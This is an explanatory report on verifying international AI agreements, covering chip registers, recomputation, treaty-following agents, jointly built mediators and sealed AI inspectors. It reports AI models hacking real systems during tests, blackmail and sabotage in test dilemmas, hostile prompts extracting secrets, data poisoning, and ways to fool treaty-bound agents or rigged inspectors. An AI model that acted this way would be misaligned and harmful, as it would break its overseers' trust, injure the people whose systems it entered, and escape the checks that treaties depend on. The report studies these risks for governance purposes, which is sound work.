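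Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from what governments might want to know: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are training a large model, and whether a model under test is the real one. They mainly argue that access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras now, years before anyone finishes a secure chip. However, states have usually refused such access because inspectors learn more than they need to. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, while Baker and colleagues put more effort into devices that would let governments reach agreements with less political will.

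One of Scher and Thiergart's ideas is for inspectors to let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A slow connection is enough to send text to users, but far too slow for the updates that thousands of chips must exchange to train a large model together. The limit would make a broad class of violations impractical without requiring anyone to look at code, though it would not show which model was running. It would require physical access to the chips and continued monitoring, but only minor changes to existing technology.

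### What engineers had built by late 2026

By late 2026, recomputation had worked in tests and some existing chips offered attestation, but other parts of a verification system existed only as designs. Nobody had shown that a complete system could withstand a determined attacker.

In the summer, Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It was also working on separate components, including memory wipes, which fill a machine's memory with random data to show that nothing else is stored there.

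*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, an announcement by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project with 16 H100 chips in a government-funded research institute. The system is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. The institute's security team will attack the system without showing Lucid its plans, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The announcement gives targets, including estimating computing work from power use to within 10% and detecting when someone moves a chip, but no results.

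| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recomputation with a tolerance for noise | Tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters |
| Exact recomputation | Demonstrated on NVIDIA chips; full imitation in software for one small model |
| Attestation | Available in existing chips, with weak protection against physical attack |
| Taps that neither side has to trust | Designed |
| Sealed computers for checking | Designed |
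| FlexHEG | Designed |

Cankaya and others describe the design for the taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use ordinary taps, so the basic technology is mature, but it lacks protection against two governments that would both like to subvert it.

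Lucid Computing also summarised a progress report by Amodo that reached a similar conclusion. The algorithms had advanced significantly, but work was "not on track" for security of the recomputing servers, proof that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Nobody had begun attacking a recomputation system to find its flaws. Lucid called its own project far from "treaty-grade" because scaling from 16 chips to 100,000 is an unsolved problem.

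Even finished tools might not change political decisions. In an interview quoted by Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause a dangerous AI race, partly because China might not pause. Verification would directly address the doubt about China. But in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported no consensus on how much verification would matter, since governments currently seem to think the rewards of moving fast outweigh the risks.

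### Computers that nobody declares

Taps, attestation and FlexHEG can only check machines that have them, so a government could follow every rule in its declared data centres and break the agreement in a hidden one.

By a rough calculation, that hidden data centre could be quite small. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses some 40% of that. At this rate, 5,000 chips would take about two months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. They would draw around seven megawatts with cooling, which is modest for an industrial site. They would not match the leading companies, because a cluster of 100,000 chips does the same work 20 times as fast. But better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given level of ability.

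Inspectors can use recomputation to prove which model produced an answer, but not that anyone acted on it. A government could let them verify a cooperative model in a declared data centre and take its real advice from another model in a locked room. Running that second model would take far fewer chips than training it. Two terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and then follow it. Searching for buildings is less reliable because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, none of which has to be large. Aarne and Petrie would also register chips made before the agreement, which a government could otherwise stockpile. They accept that small numbers of chips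 will go untracked, but think the system could still control the most powerful models.

Registers would have to be extremely accurate to achieve even that. If a country owned a million advanced chips and its register was 99% complete, 10,000 chips would be missing from the register, twice as many as in the example above.

The people who know about a large secret site may be the best remaining safeguard against it. If each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 87%. A locked room with 25 chips may need only 20 people, which lowers the chance to 18%.

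## AI agents bound to follow a treaty

Even if inspectors could prove which AI model a rival was running, that would help little if the model would break the agreement whenever its owner stood to gain. One proposal is for each state to keep its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) but build them to refuse orders that would breach the treaty.

### Promises from a party with lawless agents

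Legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe writes in *Law-Following AI 3* that states and companies act only through agents, whether people or machines. Others have little reason to accept a party's promises, even sincere ones, if it can't show that its agents will carry them out.

Suppose two companies, X and Y, agree on safety measures and promise to share the profits from advanced AI. Y then builds an agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could set up a second one, which earns money in secret and sends it directly to Y's shareholders. Because the money never passes through Y, X can't easily claim its share. If X sues, Y's agent might corrupt the court. All of this could happen without orders from Y's managers. X can foresee these risks, so it turns down the deal.

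O'Keefe's remedy is *law-following AI*, which refuses illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. X and Y would both use only law-following agents and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents. To limit clever lawyering, neither side could use AI in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it, and any ambiguity would be resolved in favour of more constraint. O'Keefe thought such a deal would probably not be watertight, but would be far more credible than one between companies with lawless agents.

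### From law to treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* applies this idea to states. A treaty-following agent obeys its *principal*, the party it acts for, except where an order would breach a designated treaty. It doesn't have to respect the law or fear punishment to comply. The treaty's text limits which goals the agent may accept and which means it may use, much like the written statements of how models should behave that AI companies already use in training.

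The paper contrasts this with a "henchman", an agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to its government's treaties. A henchman might break a treaty without being ordered to. Other states could not tell whether the government had given the order and would probably assume it had, so a government that meant to keep its word could not prove it. Human officials are less dangerous in this respect because they may have moral objections, talk to the press, or worry about sanctions and their careers. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

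Treaty-following agents are supposed to remove three obstacles to agreements on AI:

- **Intrusive monitoring.** If the agents themselves refuse forbidden orders, a rival has less need to watch the officials who give orders. It still has to confirm that the agents in use are the ones it approved, which is the problem of the previous section.
- **Promises to share benefits.** A leading state that promised others a share of its future wealth from AI could bind its agents to make the payments, which the paper thinks could make the promise almost irrevocable. That seems too strong, since the state could still switch the agents off.
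- **Loopholes.** Agents can read very long documents, so negotiators could write much more detailed treaties. They could name individual data centres and undersea cables, rule out likely evasions in advance, and add provisions that apply only if a certain technology appears. The paper concedes that longer texts may contain more contradictions and that governments often struggle to agree even on short ones.

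A treaty-following agent is a conditional commitment only if the treaty makes its obligations depend on what the rival does. If the text just forbids something, the agent complies even when the rival cheats, and its owner then gets −1 in the first section's table. A treaty can let the injured side suspend its obligations, but then someone has to decide whether the other side has cheated. If the agent decides, using evidence from its own government, the government can release it from those obligations by giving it false evidence. If arbiters decide, the agent stays bound until they rule. *Treaty-Following AI* lists suspension clauses among the things a treaty might contain, but doesn't settle who could trigger one.

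### Checking an order against the text

The paper sketches how an agent built on a current reasoning model might check an order before acting:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal, or its plan for reaching the goal, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or earlier rulings by the treaty's arbiters, and ranks the readings.
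4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to achieve the goal. Otherwise it goes ahead.

A full analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could instead use rules of thumb for routine work, look up how other agents handled similar cases, or consult a specialist legal agent.

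In a hypothetical case, A and B have a treaty that forbids their agents from entering the control network of any power company on an agreed list. An intelligence officer in A orders an agent to copy files from a small firm in B that is not on the list. While planning the job, the agent discovers that the firm maintains software for a listed power company and has a permanent connection to that company's control network.

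"Control network" could mean only the power company's own machines, in which case the order is lawful, or it could include every machine permanently connected to them. According to the preamble, the treaty is meant to stop either side from preparing attacks on the other's electricity supply. The narrow reading would defeat that purpose, because anyone could reach the grid through a supplier. The agent also finds a ruling in which the arbiters counted a contractor's laptop as part of a control network. It estimates a 70% chance that following the order would breach the treaty. The treaty allows at most 5%, so the agent refuses and offers to search the firm's public documents instead.

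The choice of a 5% limit matters. Suppose A's agents make 100,000 decisions a year, and 1,000 of these carry a risk of breach just under the limit. Agents that applied the rule perfectly would still commit about 50 breaches a year. A limit of zero would prevent these breaches, but because legal readings are rarely certain, the agents would refuse almost any action near a protected network.

The officer could also get around a refusal by splitting the job, so that one agent maps the firm's systems, a second writes a program to break in, and a third runs the program. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that each agent in a team might judge its own part lawful even if it recognises that the whole operation is not. The officer could also lie, for example by telling the agent that the firm has agreed to a security test. An agent that believes the lie could misapply the treaty even if it understands the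 treaty well.

An agent may even convince itself of facts that would make a forbidden action permissible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in setting up the test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic attributed these incidents, and the one at the UK's AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. When researchers replayed the British test, Claude Mythos 5 often took its targets for part of a simulation. An agent ordered to enter a network could similarly persuade itself that the network was not a protected one.

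### Who decides what the treaty means

Agents could apply the ordinary rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States never ratified the convention, but the State Department has repeatedly described it as stating existing customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still ambiguous or the result is absurd, Article 32 allows the interpreter to use negotiating records.

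The convention doesn't specify who may interpret a treaty, so it doesn't exclude AI agents. They already have some of the necessary skill. *Treaty-Following AI* cites an experiment in which AI-written arguments were submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition in 2025. The arguments received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect. The judges praised their organisation but found the legal analysis weaker.

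In another, more worrying experiment, language models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law and gave plausible answers about what it requires. When the researchers asked how the models had reached those answers, they found that instead of using this method, the models had done a general literature search that included unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations.

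This makes it risky to rely on an agent's written explanation of a refusal. The paper argues that states might not need the explanation, because they could test the agents until they were satisfied with the verdicts, just as people accept the rulings of judges whose minds they cannot read. Such testing works only if the agents cannot tell the tests from real orders.

The rule about past practice also gives states a way to cheat. A state could flood the internet with false accounts of how the parties had applied the treaty, in the hope that AI models would learn from them. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models in a similar way. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. The parties could limit this risk by having their agents rely only on an authenticated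 record.

Even honest agents might read the same treaty differently. One could look for the best reading, as a neutral judge would, while another could look for a defensible reading that suits its state, as a government's lawyer would. *Treaty-Following AI* considers it unlikely that states would deploy agents that entirely ignored their interests. The paper suggests that states might overlook minor differences, but the difference in the power grid example is not minor. If A's agents used the broad reading of "control network" and B's used the narrow one, B could enter through suppliers and A could not, so A would soon want the narrow reading too.

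The parties' second option is to write their own rules, since Article 31 allows them to give terms a special meaning. They could define "control network" in the treaty and set up a tribunal to settle doubtful cases. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any real ones arose, which would give agents a growing body of decisions to follow. This seems the better option for rivals, because neither has to let the other's agents judge their own conduct. But it gives the tribunal a lot of power, and states might withdraw if its rulings moved too far from what they intended.

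The parties would also have to decide how literally and how strictly agents should follow the treaty. These questions came up at a workshop on law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025, attended by more than 40 scholars. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. They suggest that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. The case for strictness is stronger between rivals, since what one side considers a sensible exception may look like cheating to the other.

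### Who answers for what an agent does

If A's agent enters the network anyway, B will want to hold A responsible. The main rules are in a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law. A state is responsible for the conduct of:

- its own organs, such as its army (Article 4);
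- bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority (Article 5);
- either of these when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions (Article 7);
- anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8);
- anyone whose conduct it acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11).

According to the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some scholars conclude that an AI agent's conduct cannot count as an act of state under current law. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the commentary requires only some human action, which could be deploying the agent or giving it an order.

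The paper therefore recommends treating agents as instruments of the state, without legal personality of their own. An agent depends completely on the computing power its state provides, and the state can stop it at any moment. This fits the tests the International Court of Justice has used to decide when a group's conduct counts as a state's own. Giving agents legal personality in international law would blur the state's responsibility for them. The safest course is to state in the treaty that each party is responsible for its agents.

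Such a clause would also close a loophole. Without it, a sophisticated agent might reason that the treaty does not apply to it, because the treaty binds only states and the agent is neither a state nor a state's representative.

If A's agents fail to make a promised payment, B will notice quickly. After a cyberattack, B would still have to prove that A's agent was the intruder, because the attack could have come from many places. If A's agents do forbidden AI research inside A's own networks, B may not find out for a long time.

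### Does training on a text carry over to new situations?

No treaty can list every order an agent might receive, so the agent has to apply the text in situations its trainers never considered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this kind of training carries over to new situations. The researchers put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training.

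| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Rate of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

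Examples of good behavior had little effect unless they also gave the reasons for it. The advice conversations in the last row worked just as well with far less text, even though the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They also led to better results in a broader automated audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

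In the experiment closest to a treaty, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the training did not target blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such training lasted through a further stage of training.

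This is good evidence that a text can improve conduct in situations it doesn't mention. But a treaty would be of little use if agents broke it in one tempting case out of five. The researchers expect more training of this kind to reduce the rate further. A treaty may also be harder to learn than a constitution. Most people can see why blackmail is wrong, but a treaty may protect one network and not a similar one because that was the best compromise available. If reasons help as much as they did here, negotiators should record why they chose each rule, and developers should train agents on those reasons as well as the rules.

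Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also got encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents developed training methods to correct ten known faults in models, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten faults already had public tests, whereas rivals would have to write a test for treaty violations. Either side could then train its agents to pass that test without making them follow the treaty in other situations.

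By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and warned that their methods might become less effective as models grew more capable. Anthropic had used those methods on every new production model since Opus 4.5, yet Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems in July. Training an agent on a text makes violations less likely, but nobody can yet guarantee that the agent will obey it.

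In all this research, the developer wanted the model to behave well. A state that had signed a treaty reluctantly might prefer an agent that could recite the text, pass the agreed tests and break the treaty elsewhere. It could train the agent on cases like the tests and leave out the training that carries over to new cases, without having to hide a secret instruction. An inspector would find this hard to distinguish from an honest failure.

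### Using other agents, or people

A government whose agent refuses an order can look for someone else to carry it out. If the treaty covers only the army's agents, the intelligence service can use its own. *Treaty-Following AI* considers wider treaties that would cover all of a government's agents, or every agent operating from its territory. The government would then have to regulate private companies and would be responsible for violations by their agents, which would make it harder to evade the treaty by using a nominally private hacker. The parties could also run treaty-following agents to police the private ones.

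The paper relies on data centres being hard to hide from satellites, spies and power grid operators. That may prevent large-scale evasion, but a single agent not bound by the treaty, running in one locked room, might be enough to break into a network.

Another gap is that developers constantly release new versions of agents, which may not be bound. The paper considers having bound agents ensure that their successors are also bound, but warns that this might require giving the bound agents dangerously wide access and authority.

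The treaty would not stop a government from using human hackers. Having to rely on people would seriously hinder a violation that needs thousands of skilled workers, but it would hardly affect a single break-in, which a few loyal specialists can already carry out.

### Would armed forces accept agents that refuse orders?

The Cambridge workshop discussed autonomous weapons as a test case. A weapon that is too ready to attack kills civilians, while one that is too cautious may refuse to fire at a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who depend on it. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the laws of war are hard to turn into exact instructions. The rule of proportionality, for example, depends on an attack's expected "military advantage", which nobody can calculate in the abstract. If a treaty used such terms, commanders could not know in advance which orders their agents would refuse.

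Giving commanders an override would solve that problem but would also let them break the treaty at will. The agent could report each override to the other side, but in wartime these reports might reveal a military operation.

Supporters can point out that many states have already endorsed a declaration that military AI must comply with the laws of war. *Treaty-Following AI* also mentions Defense Llama, a military model whose maker, Scale AI, advertises that its training data includes these laws. But a state that builds a weapon to follow the law as its own lawyers read it gives up much less than one whose weapon refuses orders that violate a treaty negotiated with its enemy.

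The laws of war mostly govern how armies use weapons rather than how engineers design them. The International Court of Justice assessed the legality of even nuclear weapons mainly by the circumstances of their use. Exceptions include biological weapons, which by their nature cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that requirements to design AI systems to obey the law fit best where rules about use cannot ensure lawful conduct. They think this may be true of highly autonomous agents that their states can barely supervise.

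They also think the case for binding agents in advance is stronger for governments than for companies. Legal immunity and pardons often protect governments and officials from punishment afterwards, and an AI agent has no fear of prison or disgrace. Few participants disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human officials. That is a reason for other people to want a government's agents bound, but it does not explain why its generals would agree. Generals are most likely to accept clear prohibitions that would put them at little disadvantage in a war they hope to survive, such as keeping AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks.

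## An agent or inspector built by both sides

When each state builds its own treaty-following agent, its rival has to judge a finished model that the owner may have trained to pass inspection. The two states could instead build one system together. Engineers from both would see the training data, code and design decisions from the start, so neither side would have to work out what the other had built in private. The system might be deleted after reading both sides' secrets and answering one question, or it might enforce a treaty for decades.

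An agent or inspector built by both sides would be a delegate for principals who don't trust each other. Long before anyone proposed using AI as the delegate, economists began studying under what conditions a delegate can bind its principal.

### When a delegate binds its principal

If a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the buyer can't convincingly refuse to pay more than $16,000. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that an agent might do better. If the seller knows that the agent's board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits its principal.

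Schelling also showed that such a commitment can fail if it depends on a third party who is willing to renegotiate. The buyer could bet someone $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. But the seller could then offer that person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, leaving them with nothing.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when both sides delegate to agents whose contracts everyone knows, any *Pareto optimal* outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the program games described earlier, by contrast, mutual racing always remained an equilibrium alongside the better ones.

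Secrecy largely prevents delegation from working as a commitment, just as undetectable deviations undo cooperation in a program game. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments when both sides know that principals can motivate their agents perfectly and that principals and agents have the same preferences over income and effort. These conditions rarely hold exactly, and Katz found that when they don't, terms meant only to motivate an agent can also commit it. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other cases in which secret delegation helps, depending partly on whether the game is repeated and how likely the other side is to learn the instructions.

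Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which merely hiring an agent can signal that a player will reject a low offer. One player offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the first player offers $1. If the responder instead pays for an agent, the first player sees the agent but not the contract, and may reason that nobody would pay for an agent who accepts $1. In that case, the first player offers $5.

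This works only if the responder cannot quietly change the contract afterwards. It also requires one player to move after the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides choose at the same time, so if their instructions are secret, mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

### One delegate for both sides

Two rivals who hire the same delegate can keep their instructions secret from each other, but the delegate knows both sets. Gerratana (2007), in *Games with Externalities and Delegation to a Common Agent*, studied whether the delegate's knowledge is enough for cooperation. In one of his examples, two countries take a dispute to a neighbouring state or an international organisation, which will usually care about the outcome.

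In his Prisoner's Dilemma, each country gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose the mediator values mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 1 and defection by only one country at 2. Each country lets the mediator choose for it and promises to pay the mediator 2 if the mediator chooses defection, which makes it worthwhile for the mediator to punish the other country for defecting.

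If both countries delegate, the mediator has both cooperate. If B instead decides for itself and defects, the mediator gets 2 by cooperating on A's behalf and 3 (1 plus the payment) by defecting, so it defects to punish B. But if B tosses a coin between cooperating and defecting, the mediator expects 4 from cooperating on A's behalf and 3.5 from defecting. It therefore has A cooperate, and B averages 5 instead of 4.

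Gerratana shows that cooperation survives such tricks only if

u(C,C) + u(D,D) = u(C,D) + u(D,C),

where u is the value the mediator places on each outcome. In other words, how much the mediator cares about one side's choice must not depend on what the other side does. Real mediators will seldom meet this condition exactly. A mediator with no stake in the outcome meets it automatically, because all four values are the same. That is a reason for rivals to build a mediator instead of appointing one. A neighbouring state has interests of its own, whereas a simple program can punish defection because its code requires it.

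Experiments with AI agents support the basic idea. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two agents learned by trial and error to defect when they played without a mediator. When they could let a mediator choose their moves, they almost always did, and the mediator learned to cooperate only if both agents were using it. With three players, the simplest mediator got two of them to cooperate, and the third exploited them. A more constrained mediator fixed this.

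Players can also design the mediator themselves. *CoopEval* (2026) is a test in which language models each propose a mediator and then vote on the proposals. Each proposal lists the move the mediator will make for each number of players who delegate to it. For two players, it could be "race if one delegates, restrain if both do", which anyone can check by reading it.

A mediator of this kind has to control the parties' actions. For an AI treaty, that would mean control over data centres or weapons, which governments are unlikely to hand over early. They might be more willing to let a shared system examine their secrets and answer a question about them.

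### An inspector that forgets what it has read

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that an AI model could play the part of a trusted third party. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its users' private data safely, and the company wants to keep its business secrets. The two proceed roughly as follows:

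1. They agree on a model and the exact wording of the question.
2. They agree on what the model may read, here the company's code and database.
3. They agree on the only permitted answers, "yes" and "no".
4. The model reads the material inside a sealed environment and answers.
5. The operators erase everything the model held in memory.

Two governments could use the same design to find out whether a developer's records describe a banned experiment. A language model would examine the records and report only the answer, much as an information barrier does with gamma-ray measurements. The barrier can only compare numbers with a threshold, whereas a language model can read thousands of pages of notes and code and judge what work they describe.

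The design assumes that someone has already checked the model for hidden instructions, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the inspector can only answer "yes" or "no", a rigged one can leak at most one bit per question, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of questions. Even then, a rigged inspector could give a false answer.

An honest model can also make mistakes, and the inspected side may try to cause them. Both sides would want a model whose weights they can examine, but as Shumailov and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can search in private for inputs that fool the model. A government could try thousands of versions of its records and submit one that produced the answer it wanted. The two sides could make this harder by recording fingerprints of the files before picking the inspector at random from a list of approved models.

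The environment also has to be sealed. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into it, which the parties X-ray and compare with the blueprints. A metal cage would block radio signals, and the chip's memory would lose its contents when the power went off. A more practical option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When they wrote, the versions on AI chips could not guarantee that memory was cleared, so operators would have had to switch the power off and on between uses.

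In September 2026, Duddu and He presented a working prototype in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They tested three small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as answering questions about a confidential document. Hostile prompts made the unprotected models reveal secret details in 59% to 100% of cases. They then trained the models to resist these prompts and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. This cut the rate to between 1% and 3% and lowered the models' scores on general tests by less than six percentage points.

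That risk of exposure may be acceptable for a bank, but it is high for a military secret. If each hostile question has a 1% chance of exposing something, 100 questions have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Rivals would need the much stricter limit of fixed questions and one-word answers.

The system is fast enough to use. Checking an answer took about nine seconds, or about 40 when the system had to rewrite it. Purely cryptographic methods, which don't require trust in a chip, have needed about five minutes per token for a model of similar size. But Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the chip's manufacturer and exclude attacks that infer secrets from physical traces such as timing, and the United States and China would not accept either condition.

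### Negotiating inside a sealed box

In some negotiations, each side has to show the other something valuable before they can reach an agreement. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. AI developers face the same problem if one has a safety method, or evidence of a danger, that would also help its competitors build better models.

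*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent reveals everything to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. If they agree, the environment releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the conversation. People can't negotiate this way because they can't forget an idea on request.

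Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor can take the idea without paying, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40. Inside the box, the inventor gets that 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70 in total, and the investor gets 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium if the agents are faithful and the environment is secure enough.

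What counts as secure enough depends on the value of the secret. They suggest splitting it among environments from different suppliers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. If the chance of catching any one supplier is *p* and each would pay a penalty *C*, the arrangement protects secrets worth up to

Φ = *kC*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a penalty of $10 million and a 50% chance of detection, one supplier can protect a secret worth $10 million, and three can protect one worth $210 million. The formula offers states less assurance, because some secrets could decide a war and no court can fine a government that orders its suppliers to open the box.

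Stephenson and colleagues also explain why it may be better to show an agent everything than to prove selected facts. They imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, but the product is an elephant. The proof is valid, but the buyer didn't know to ask about feeding. METR's questionnaires had the same weakness. An agent that can read all the material has a better chance of noticing things its principal didn't think to ask about.

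The agents don't have to be perfect. A spending limit protects the investor from an agent that pays too much, and the inventor's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. In one example, the limit let the investor tolerate errors 50% larger. But the model assumes that the agents' errors are independent of each other and of the invention's complexity.

Current models also use the box badly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent and varied the information each one received about its surroundings. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed.

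| What the agent learned | Average disclosure, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.30 |
| The environment is sealed, with no proof | 0.45 |
| The environment is sealed, and a check confirms it | 0.47 |
| The environment is supposedly sealed, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models became more guarded when the check failed, but their reactions varied widely when it succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o became much more secretive. On average, the bare claim, which anyone could make, increased disclosure far more than the proof did, so a rival could exploit the agent by lying to it.

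Bottazzi and Park were trying to explain an unexpected earlier result. They had given AI players of the board game Diplomacy a sealed channel for secret talks and expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. None of the agents in the later test was actually in a sealed environment, and low disclosure may sometimes reflect caution about the deal itself. Still, it seems unwise to rely on the agent to judge the proof. Ordinary software could check it and start the agent only if the check succeeds.

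### Merging into a single successor

A more ambitious idea is for two AI systems to replace themselves with one that serves both their aims. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested in 2019 that AI systems might coordinate far more cheaply than people because they could merge in this way. The method relies on *utility functions*, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. The merged system would maximise a weighted sum,

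U = *w*U_A + (1 − *w*)U_B,

where *w* is the share of influence that A has negotiated.

Suppose there are three policies. The first is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, the second is worth 7 to each, and the third is worth 10 to B and nothing to A. With equal weights, the compromise scores 7 and the others 5, so the merged system chooses the compromise. If A's weight, *w*, is above 0.7, it chooses A's favourite. B could also cheat under equal weights by claiming that its favourite is worth 15, which would raise that policy's score to 7.5, above the compromise. Rivals therefore have to agree on both the weights and how to measure what each side wants. A later section covers how they might divide the gains.

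The two sides may also disagree about facts. Suppose A thinks a training run has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, B thinks the chance is 1%, and they have equal weights. Each judges a joint plan by its own forecast, so in deciding what to do after an accident, A's wishes count for 0.5 × 0.10 and B's for 0.5 × 0.01. The best plan by both sides' forecasts therefore gives A ten times as much influence as B if the accident happens, and slightly less than B if it doesn't. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this result in 2017. The plan works like a bet that both sides would be content with when they made it, but the loser might not be afterwards.

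As *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* explains, merging suits systems whose goals exist as compact formulas. Today's models have no such formula that anyone could extract and add to another, and neither do governments. They could write a joint statement of aims and train a new model on it, but Anthropic's experiments with its constitution suggest that the model would follow the text only most of the time.

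### An arbiter above both sides

The same essay considers a system that would judge whether existing agents' promises are sincere, without replacing those agents. This arbiter would have far more computing power than any of them and probably no goals of its own. Several agents of similar ability would build it together, so each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. It would not punish anyone, which might make it easier to accept. Its verdicts could still be enough to sustain a conditional commitment, because if it judged one agent insincere, the other would no longer be bound to restraint.

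It is unclear how much more capable than its subjects such an arbiter would have to be. According to the essay, a person couldn't predict what a salamander will do next from a snapshot of its brain, even though a human brain is vastly larger. The arbiter would probably have to rely partly on a system's history and small inconsistencies in its behavior.

A jointly built agent or inspector would also be expensive, because it would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the systems it judged. If it cost more than the gains from the agreements it made possible, nobody would pay for it. The essay suggests that the need might be temporary, because once rivals had made their most valuable agreements, they would have less left to arbitrate. AI companies and safety organisations could start such a project, or AI systems could later. One unusually trusted AI system might also offer its services to the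 others.

### A joint laboratory

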